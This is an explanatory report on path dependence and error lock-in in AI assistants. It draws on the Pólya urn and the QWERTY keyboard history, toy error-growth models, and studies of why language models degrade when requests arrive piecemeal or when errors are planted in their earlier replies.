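# Path dependence and error lock-in in adaptive AI collaborators

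## What path dependence and error lock-in mean

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of events, especially early ones, and not only on which events occurred. This matters for AI because many systems now work with the same person over long periods, and what they do later depends partly on what they concluded earlier. This is usually useful because people don't have to explain their project again each time. It becomes a problem when an early conclusion was wrong and the system keeps building on it after the person has provided everything needed to correct it.

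Suppose a user wants help polishing a memo for a review the next day. The assistant takes "review" to mean a board meeting, so it makes the draft strategic and upbeat. The user then explains that the meeting is an engineering postmortem, where people work out why a rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds causes and remedies. But the memo still plays down the failure and gives too little operational detail, because the assistant edited the board version when it should have started again. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made up this exchange in *Clarification Is Not Correction* to illustrate a pattern they then tested for in two of Google's Gemini models.

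Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found much the same thing when they ran language models on logs of real conversations. One user wanted a chart built with Vico, a library for Android apps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote code that imported from packages that do not exist. The user objected and pasted in the correct syntax. The model agreed and changed the function names to match, but kept the non-existent packages. When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation and kept the user's messages, it got the packages right.

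### The collaborator, its task model and the store

An *adaptive collaborator* is an AI system whose behaviour towards a user or task changes with its past interactions. Its *task model* is its current account of what the user wants and how the task works. This account may be unwritten. In the memo example, it is roughly "the readers are board members", and it shows only in the prose.

The effect of earlier interactions is held in a *store*, and the kind of store largely determines how hard a mistake is to remove. In an ordinary chat the store is the conversation, because the text a language model receives each time it replies, its *context*, normally includes its own earlier replies. An agent on a long job may also write notes for its own later use. Some systems have a memory that persists across conversations, and training can move the effect of past interactions into a network's weights,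 the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A system may also keep explicit beliefs about its user, such as a probability that she prefers the shorter route. The last store is the user, who may believe something because the assistant said it and give instructions based on that belief.

How well a repair works depends on where the error is stored. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) distinguishes two ways a mistake can carry over from one turn to the next in systems with long-term memory. The system can write the mistake into memory, or the mistake can influence the follow-up questions. Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the questions alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the error.

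### An urn and a keyboard

The standard toy model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. As the draws continue indefinitely, the share of red balls settles towards a fixed value, but at the outset every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Early draws have the most effect on the final share of red. If the first ball is red, the share rises from a half to two thirds, which is also the average final share after that draw. The hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The order of the draws doesn't affect the urn's contents, since five reds and three blues leave the same mix in any sequence. History matters here because early draws influence later ones, so a definition of path dependence has to mention the early course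 of events as well as their order.

Economists took up the idea in the 1980s to explain why markets sometimes settle on one of several technologies. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, applied it to the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, which its inventors had adapted to the Remington, a QWERTY machine. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Retraining people was expensive and rebuilding machines was getting cheaper, so manufacturers of rival machines switched to QWERTY. David's version of the urn has stronger feedback than the simple one, and a single colour eventually fills almost all of it.

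*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes the general process. When technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit an economy to a path that is inefficient and hard to leave. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), adds that this can happen even if every individual choice is rational. Similarly, each of an AI assistant's replies may be a sensible continuation of the one before, even as the conversation as a whole goes in the wrong direction.

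The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the claim that QWERTY is the worse keyboard and the theory behind the story, as Lewin recounts in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001). Their challenge helps separate lock-in from path dependence in general, much of which is harmless. An assistant that happened to indent the first file of a project with four spaces, and has done so ever since, is path dependent, but two spaces would have worked equally well. Lock-in in the economists' sense, according to a reference article at FindLaw, requires a better alternative that people know about and could switch to at no great cost.

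*Error lock-in* is the corresponding notion for adaptive collaborators. It occurs when an early error persists even though the evidence or feedback received since would have been enough to avoid it from a fresh start. If the user in the memo example had never mentioned the postmortem, the assistant would have stayed wrong, but only because it lacked information, so this would not be lock-in. The Vico case does qualify, since the same user messages led to correct code when the model's old replies were removed.

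### Why a bad start need not matter

It is not obvious that early errors should persist, because an ideal Bayesian learner recovers from a bad start quite fast. Such a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by the rules of probability theory as observations come in.

Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and each new observation is twice as probable under the right hypothesis as under the wrong one. Each observation then doubles the right-hand side of the odds. After three observations the odds are 9 to 8, still slightly in favour of the wrong hypothesis. After four they are 9 to 16, so the right hypothesis has a probability of 64%, and after seven, 93%. Even if the odds start at a million to one against the right hypothesis, twenty such observations make it slightly more probable than the wrong one.

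The order of the observations makes no difference, because the learner only multiplies, and the order of the factors doesn't change a product. If a misleading observation favours the wrong hypothesis 2 to 1, the learner needs one extra good observation to cancel it, whether it comes at the beginning or the end.

The order in which a language model receives information can affect its final state. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that estimates an unknown curve from a few known points and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Given the same points in different orders, the Gaussian process always reached the same final state, but the language model could reach different ones. When the least informative points came first, the language model stayed confident for longer while hardly revising its estimate.

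Even for an ideal learner, though, the protection has conditions, and it fails in three ways.

One is that the learner has already ruled the truth out. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can recover, as the example shows, but a hypothesis with a probability of zero cannot, since zero times anything is zero. Lin and colleagues describe the memo assistant in roughly these terms. It should have kept several readings of "review" alive. It acted as if only one were possible, and the correction then had nothing to strengthen. (They infer this from the model's output. Nobody has looked inside and found a probability of zero.)

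The learner may also be unable to represent the truth, which statisticians call *misspecification*. For example, a robot that cannot represent carpets will not learn that its user wants the carpet kept clean.

The third way is that the learner's evidence is partly its own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input names Maxwell as the author. In the words of *Shaking the foundations* (2021), such an agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". Draws from the urn likewise give information only about what earlier draws put there, not about the outside world. The problem seems to be common in conversations. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used a language model to sort wrong final answers by cause, and more than 70% to 90%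 of them were traced to the answering model's earlier replies.

### Errors that add up, stay or grow

A long interaction can go wrong without any lock-in. If each step of a task carries the same small risk of error, the risks *compound* over many steps, even though no error causes another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a 99% chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting all of them right drops below one half at 69 steps. In *amplification*, an earlier error makes later ones more likely or larger. *Persistence* lies between compounding and amplification, and means that an error stays as it is.

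A one-line recursion separates persistence from amplification. Let e(t) be the size of the error in the task model at turn t, and let

e(t+1) = a(1 − k) e(t).

Here *a* is the factor by which an error grows or shrinks in one turn if nobody intervenes, and *k* is the share of the error that feedback removes each turn. The error persists unchanged when *a* = 1 and *k* = 0, and fades by itself when *a* is below 1.

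When a = 1.1, each turn makes the error 10% larger, so without correction it grows 2.6-fold in ten turns. If feedback removes 5% of the error each turn (*k* = 0.05), it still grows by about half over the same period. The break-even *k* is about 0.09, and any higher value shrinks the error. At *k* = 0.2, just over a quarter of it is left after ten turns. Only the correction differs between these cases, so lock-in depends on both the system and the feedback it gets. An assistant whose mistakes grow when its user skims the output may do perfectly well for a user who checks it.

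This model is an illustration, not fitted to data. The error in a task model is not a single number, and both *a* and *k* would change from one turn to the next. Wang and colleagues make a similar point using a different toy model, also with invented parameters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors never go away, about one run in ten is still going after 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of *recovery*, meaning that its state becomes accurate again, about six in ten are still going.

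*k* measures what feedback actually removes, which can be very different from how much feedback is available. Wang and colleagues had instances of Anthropic's Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and the agents didn't use that evidence in 88% of these cases. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out runs in which agents noticed and fixed their mistakes. These figures therefore don't measure how often agents recover in general, but they do show that the record can contain evidence against an error while *k* is close to zero.

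There is some evidence that errors can level off rather than keep growing. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar recursion, with random disturbances and a corrective term for reminders. It measured how far a model's predictions had drifted from those of a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which kept to the user's goal. Over the eight turns of a rewriting task, the drift levelled off. In simulated customer-service conversations, restating the goal lowered the average drift by 6% to 12%. If the recursion above includes a constant amount of new error at each step, the total also settles at a finite level whenever a(1 − k) is below 1.

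It is less clear how much this proves, because the test models were small or are now old, and the conversations lasted only eight turns. Dongre and colleagues also found that the further a model had drifted, the more it tended to come back at the next turn, which they interpreted as a restoring force. But for two of the three models in that analysis, the slope of this relationship was close to −1, which means that the drift at one turn predicted almost nothing about the drift at the next. Random fluctuation around a fixed average would produce the same pattern. Their data are therefore evidence against runaway growth over a few turns, but only weak evidence that anything pulls an error back.

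### The fresh-start test

One can test whether an error is a case of lock-in by giving the same evidence to the system in a different order, or to a system with no history, and comparing the results.

Lin and colleagues did the first. They wrote short tasks in which one message was ambiguous and another cleared up the ambiguity, and they varied which came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clear message came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous one did. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. They acknowledge that other kinds of sensitivity to order, such as giving extra weight to the latest message, could account for part of the gap. Models can also give extra weight to what comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that the same piece of evidence moved several models' stated beliefs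 more when it came first among ten items than when it came later.

Newer models still show the effect, but possibly for a different reason. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the order of search results made a difference of 26 percentage points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the task supplied all the evidence, the difference was zero for both. This suggests that these models weigh evidence fairly evenly when they have all of it, and that order matters because it changes what they look up next.

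An arithmetic problem from Huang and colleagues illustrates the comparison with a fresh start. A user reveals the problem one piece at a time: John has an 80-foot tree, he can use 80% of it, he cuts that into 4-foot logs, each log makes 5 planks, and each plank sells for $1.20. When told about the tree, the model (Qwen3-4B, a small one) assumed a cylinder 10 inches across, though the user had given no diameter, and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used that volume in every later reply, getting 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and finally $97.80. The right answer is $96. The invented diameter would have cancelled out, but the volume should have been about 43.6 cubic feet, and that error carried through to the final answer. When the model's own replies were removed and the user's messages left unchanged, it divided 64 feet by 4, got 16 logs, and answered $96.

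Sometimes an agent makes the same mistake again after a fresh start, which means that its history is not the cause and clearing it will not help. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

What a fresh start involves depends on where the early mistake is stored. For a conversation, it means opening a new one with the same information. For notes or a memory, it means wiping them and supplying the original evidence again. For weights, it means training a second network from the beginning, which can be very expensive. A person cannot be reset, so the comparison has to be with other people who never saw the mistake.

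## Assistants that answer before they have the whole request

In an ordinary chat, an assistant can make a mistake before the user has finished explaining what she wants. It guesses the missing details and answers, and its guesses stay in the conversation while she supplies the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this hurts performance. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, and several later studies reuse its data or design.

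### One request in five pieces

Laban and colleagues took tasks from existing benchmarks, where the whole request comes in one message, and cut each request into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version has five pieces. The first piece always gives the aim, which here is to find how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four each add one detail: who the fight is with, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and how fast they melt.

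Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 8 melt in that time, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours to have 60. An assistant that knows everything except the melting rate will answer 3 hours, and nothing about that answer will look wrong. It will have to discard the answer when it learns the melting rate.

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces of the request and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it to suit. The assistant was not told that the request would come in parts. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces, so the assistant often had several tries.

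As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Scores would have dropped here too if splitting the request had lost information or made the wording harder to follow.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about twenty documents. The experiment used 600 requests and 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten runs for each combination of model, request and format produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

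Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces. The average score was 39% lower than with the full request, while the bulleted list kept 95.1% of the full-request score. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment with 31 requests and two models, splitting the request into two parts was enough to lower performance.

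Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. A new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should be translated, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Worse on average, or just less predictable?

The researchers divided the loss into two parts, using the ten runs on each request. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly how well the model does in a good run. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They calculated both for each request and averaged the results. Aptitude fell 16% and unreliability rose 112%. In split conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same request were about 50 points apart.

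Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep their ability but lose their reliability. Their measures somewhat favour that conclusion. Four of the six tasks allow only right or wrong answers. On those, a model that fails a request in three runs out of ten and one that fails in seven both get the maximum scores for aptitude and unreliability. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every request, its aptitude score would hardly change, and nearly all of the loss would count as unreliability. So the figures show that good runs are still possible, but not that the model's ability is intact.

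Laban and colleagues also tested whether reducing randomness made the models more reliable. Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When GPT-4o had the full request, lowering its temperature from the default to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In split conversations, about 30 points remained even with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable in practice, even at that setting. Laban and colleagues explain the remaining unreliability by what this report calls amplification, in which one different word in an early turn can change the course of the rest of the conversation.

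### Four proposed causes

The paper's appendix examines the conversation logs and proposes four causes, one of which is that models answer too early. On code and maths, conversations in which the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. The average rose steadily as the first attempt came later, reaching 64.4 when the model waited until the last fifth. The other four tasks didn't allow this comparison because models usually attempted an answer straight away.

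This is a correlation, since nobody made the models wait, and the problems on which a model waits may differ from the others. The scoring may also contribute, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers measured lateness as a share of the turns that took place, a correct first answer always counted as late.

Another proposed cause is that models rely too much on their previous answers. Attempts grew longer as conversations went on, and the final ones were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full request. Even working programs were longer, averaging 850 characters in split conversations and 668 when the request came all at once. This is consistent with an assistant patching its old draft, as in the memo example.

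Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user provided new documents each turn, so the citations showed which ones the model used. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to the newest documents, compared with 8% for those from the second or third turn.

The last cause is the length of the model's replies. On five of the six tasks (all but tool calls), a model scored 10% to 50% higher in the runs with its shortest replies than in those with its longest. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with things the user said. Replies from the two reasoning models were 33% longer on average, which may be why the extra thinking didn't help.

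Early answers, patched drafts and long replies all add guesses to the context or keep them there. Neglect of the middle turns is a different problem, and could occur even in a long document with no assistant replies. Telling the two problems apart requires changing the conversation and observing the effect.

### What a reminder recovers

Laban and colleagues tried two simple remedies on four of the tasks. In one, the user restated every piece of the request in a final message. In the other, each user message repeated all the pieces revealed so far.

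| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, recap every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

For GPT-4o, the final recap recovered about half of the loss, while a recap every turn recovered less than a fifth. Recapping every turn is the more realistic remedy, because a real user doesn't know which message will be the last. It may do worse because a recap of an incomplete request can still lead the model to guess.

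Comparing the final recap with the bulleted list is close to a fresh-start test. The last message contains the same pieces in both, and the main difference is that the recap follows an earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list and 76.6 with the recap, even though it had also had earlier chances to answer correctly in the recap condition. The user's earlier messages were true and contained the same information as the recap, so the assistant's own replies are the obvious explanation for the lower score. But the extra length could also explain it, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

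When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. Like the bulleted list, this puts the whole request in one message.

### Unreliable models or misunderstood users?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this diagnosis. They consider early guessing sensible, because developers train assistants to be helpful and people don't want to answer many questions first. They attribute the problem to the model interpreting each user as if she were the average user. Suppose the assistant has answered a question about snowballs with "3 hours," and the user replies that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. She means that the answer is wrong, but the model may take her silence about the 3 hours as approval.

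They express the argument as a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, I the user's intent and R the reply. Then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C), summed over the possible intents I.

The first factor is how the model replies once the intent is settled, and the second is the probability it gives to that intent. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the second factor and argue that bigger models cannot remove it, because users leave necessary information out of the conversation.

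That is true of the early turns, but by the last turn of a split conversation the user has supplied everything, and models can nearly always work out the intent from the same pieces in a bulleted list. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models as evidence that size doesn't help, but 60% is the share of the score that models kept in Laban and colleagues' results.

One proposed remedy is a second language model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. The mediator follows rules that another model writes by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with full requests and 48.5% when requests were split across messages, and the mediator raised the latter score to 72.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 94.7% with full requests, 60.8%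 with split ones and 81.9% with the mediator. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a memory system that retrieved facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

This gain fits either explanation, because the assistant sees only the rewritten request, not the old replies. One of the mediator's rules is to collect details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore what the AI said. The bulleted list, which involves no interpretation of the user, did better still in Laban and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with it on the same four tasks. The two experiments differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that interpretation is not the main bottleneck.

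Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *SeDT*, which is that nothing in a conversation marks which earlier turns matter. They gave each piece of the user's request a relevance score and showed the model the labelled pieces at the final turn. This beat the plain split conversation in all nine combinations of model and task. But it also gathers the pieces in one place, as a recap does, so the gain may not come from the scores. The labels also look doubtful, because in the paper's own worked example the method marks the question the user wants answered as "uncertain".

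*Breaking Contextual Inertia* includes a case in which the user openly corrects mistakes, leaving little room for misunderstanding. The simulated user first states a complete maths problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 66.9% of these problems, and 82.2% after training designed to make it rely less on its earlier replies. Many of the original failures were therefore avoidable without clearer wording from the user.

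### Taking the old replies out

A more direct test is to remove the assistant's replies and keep the user's messages unchanged, as Huang and colleagues did with the tree problem. Across a full set of split maths problems, this partly restored accuracy. The user's wording was the same both times, so it cannot explain the failures alone.

They also looked at real conversations with GPT-5.2. A second model judged that an earlier reply had contaminated 14.3% of the 729 responses they checked, most often because GPT-5.2 kept to an old assumption or format after the user had asked for something else. To test whether length was responsible, they took the 96 responses in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no contamination in the new responses. This suggests that the content of the earlier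 replies was responsible, but the test is easier to pass than it looks, because a bug cannot carry over from text that doesn't contain it. The researchers had also selected responses that had gone wrong, so some would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the largest test of this kind, with five models and Laban and colleagues' six tasks. They replayed 2,973 split conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The average gap between full and split requests was about 0.19, so replacing the earlier replies closed roughly a seventh of it.

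The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 for tool calls but fell by 0.133 for code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its replies, while the other four models scored higher. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Length made little difference, since in a subset of 264 conversations one "Acknowledged" per turn had almost the same effect as repeating the word to match the original length.

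Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations where splitting the request had lowered the score, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there with the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements made no difference, though, and about one in ten made the result worse. Replies near the end mattered no more than earlier ones, and two thirds of the conversations that could be improved had more than one reply whose replacement helped. Position alone is therefore not enough to find the faulty inference, and a rule such as "drop the oldest replies" would miss many of the harmful ones.

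Here too, a second attempt can succeed by luck. To account for this, Li and colleagues also replayed 40 conversations with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, unchanged. Replays with one reply replaced scored 0.085 higher on average than the unchanged replays. Those with every reply replaced scored 0.358 higher, a much larger effect than in the full set, probably because all 40 conversations had gone badly.

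The old replies therefore cause part of the loss, and possibly much of it in conversations that have already gone wrong. But even with every reply neutralised and every piece of the request present, the models scored well below their level when given the full request at once. Some of the remaining loss may come from having to assemble the request from scattered messages, and some from the replacement itself, since a conversation full of "Acknowledged" is odd to continue.

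The replays rule out the explanation that the user's messages are too unclear on their own, but they are consistent with a weaker form of the intent-mismatch account. When the conversation contains a draft, the assistant could mistake the user's next message for approval of it. Deleting old replies also removes that ambiguity.

### Training for the same answer by any route

If a model can solve a problem stated all at once, its answer can serve as a training target for the same problem split across a conversation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* does this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded answers more likely. The researchers first collected split conversations in which the model succeeded less often than it did with the full problem, then used two rewards to train its final reply.

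One reward is for a correct answer. The other measures how natural the reply would have been if the model had seen the whole problem in one message. For a reply m with n tokens (words or parts of words), it is

R = [ π(m₁ | q) · π(m₂ | q, m₁) · … · π(mₙ | q, m₁, …, mₙ₋₁) ]^(1/n),

where q is the full problem and π is the probability that the original model, before training, gives to each token. A reply that builds on an invented number scores badly, because the original model would be unlikely to write that number after reading the full problem.

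Qwen3-4B improved from 77.2% to 90.3% on split maths problems and from 37.0% to 55.2% on split programming tasks, although all the training problems were maths. Much of the gain on maths came from practising on split conversations, since training with only the reward for correct answers reached 83.9%. Models trained with only the second reward did about as well as models trained with both.

The training made the models more selective about reusing their earlier replies. Before training, GPT-4o rated the models' final replies as very similar to their previous ones in most cases, and about equally so whether the conversation had gone well or badly. After training, the similarity stayed high in the good conversations and fell in the bad ones. Correction requires this selectivity, because a model that dropped every earlier reply would also lose the useful drafts.

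The target is only as good as the model's answer to the full problem, so the method cannot fix a mistake the model would have made from a fresh start. All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) pursues the same aim with a related method that uses a standard version of the context to guide training. Other researchers train models to wait until they have enough information before answering. This works about as well on split requests, according to *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, but it doesn't help a user who wants a wrong answer corrected.

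### Newer models, and users who are not simulations

The loss persists in models from 2026, but its size varies widely. Of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest gap between its scores on full and split requests, at 0.137 on their scale. Grok 4.5 had the best score with full requests but a larger gap, 0.164. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 0.224.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found smaller losses on a different kind of task, answering questions that need facts from several documents. The systems they tested searched a collection of documents before answering. Over 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, revealing the question in pieces lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average when the search used all of the user's messages so far. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7 points out of 100, while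 GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores overall, lost 5.4. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma when given the whole question at once, but the two were level when the question came in pieces.

So at least one model keeps nearly all of its accuracy, and a high score on complete questions doesn't predict which model will. Even Gemma became less predictable, as the spread between its good and bad runs nearly doubled. Part of the average loss also didn't come from earlier answers. Rewording the question as a list of clues was enough to make some search methods find the wrong documents, and the oldest method, which matches keywords, lost 11.7 points that way. But even when both versions had found all the relevant documents, the split conversations scored 11.6 points lower.

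These results may not carry over to the flagship models that have followed GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and they come almost entirely from simulated users. Laban and colleagues checked 200 of their conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid, but the setup was artificial. Their simulated user always states the aim first, adds something new each turn, never gives up and has always supplied the whole request by the end. For these reasons, Laban and colleagues think real conversations go wrong more often than their simulations.

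There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A real user can object to a wrong draft, while the simulated user moves on to the next piece of the request. Real follow-up messages also depend less on what came before: Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of them could stand alone. They also found that removing all the assistant's earlier replies from real conversations slightly lowered the quality of the next answer, which suggests those replies do more good than harm on average. The experiments also leave out open-ended work such as fiction, where an early guess may not count as an error.

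In their replay experiments, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed to isolate the effect of the assistant's replies. This is a further limit, because a person who received a different reply would often have written something different next, and might have caught the mistake sooner or been misled by it. Studies that plant errors on purpose have the same limit if they script the user.

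## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own record

A model that has already made several mistakes in a task is more likely to make another. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied long answers made up of many small items, such as the entries of a large matrix. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, models got later ones right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that the early errors caused the later ones, because a model that is bad at multiplying matrices would get entries wrong throughout the answer anyway.

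Researchers write mistakes into the record of a model's earlier work, or correct the mistakes the model made, and leave the task unchanged. If the model does worse with the mistakes in place, the task's difficulty can't be the reason.

### A running total of dictionary words

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which every step is easy. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one or more words, and the model replies with the running total of their values. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39.

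The design separates planning from execution. When an agent that books flights picks a bad one, it is hard to tell whether it chose the wrong things to compare or compared them badly. Here the user's words are the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so any mistake must come from execution.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The user named one word per turn, and the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The models stayed almost perfect for long stretches when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers, but struggled when they also had to keep a running total.

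### How far a constant error rate would go

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, an accuracy of 99% per step gives the same 69 steps that Wang and colleagues calculated, and 99.9% gives 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete about ten times as many steps. The illusion in the paper's title is that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, even though it greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish.

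The formula describes pure compounding and assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. A horizon of 15 turns would require a constant per-turn accuracy of about 95.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy turn by turn. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so they counted each error only once. Accuracy still fell as the task went on, which means the model was making new errors more often.

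### Separating past errors from sheer length

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong replies and compared accuracy at turn 100, so the amount of history was always the same. If accuracy declines from turn 1 to turn 100 with a fully correct history, the decline must come from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the errors.

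Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Length alone hardly affected three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), which were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. This is a form of amplification that the horizon formula leaves out.

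Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may be why self-conditioning was no weaker in them and, if anything, stronger.

In this experiment, the model needs its previous total to calculate the next one, so a strange total might make the sum itself harder. Amit and colleagues used a task without this problem. The model receives a long string of DNA letters and replaces each with its partner (A with T, C with G), so the right answer for one letter doesn't depend on the answers before it. They took the models' own answers, added or fixed some errors, and had the model write the next letter again. Wrong letters still lowered accuracy. The share of errors in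 the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than fixing errors raised it. Length also lowered accuracy, but 95% of that loss had occurred by about the 67th letter. This figure is less certain than the others because they estimated the effect of length statistically and didn't vary length directly.

Signs of self-conditioning also appear in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read the annotated logs of failed agents on three benchmarks and found similar patterns in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). Nobody had planted errors in these runs, though, and deciding whether an agent's step was a mistake took some judgement.

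### What helped with the running total

Asking the models to check themselves did little. When Sinha and colleagues told them to recalculate the whole sum before each new turn, the Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which also plants errors, reports that models fail to correct mistakes in their own output despite having the knowledge to do so.

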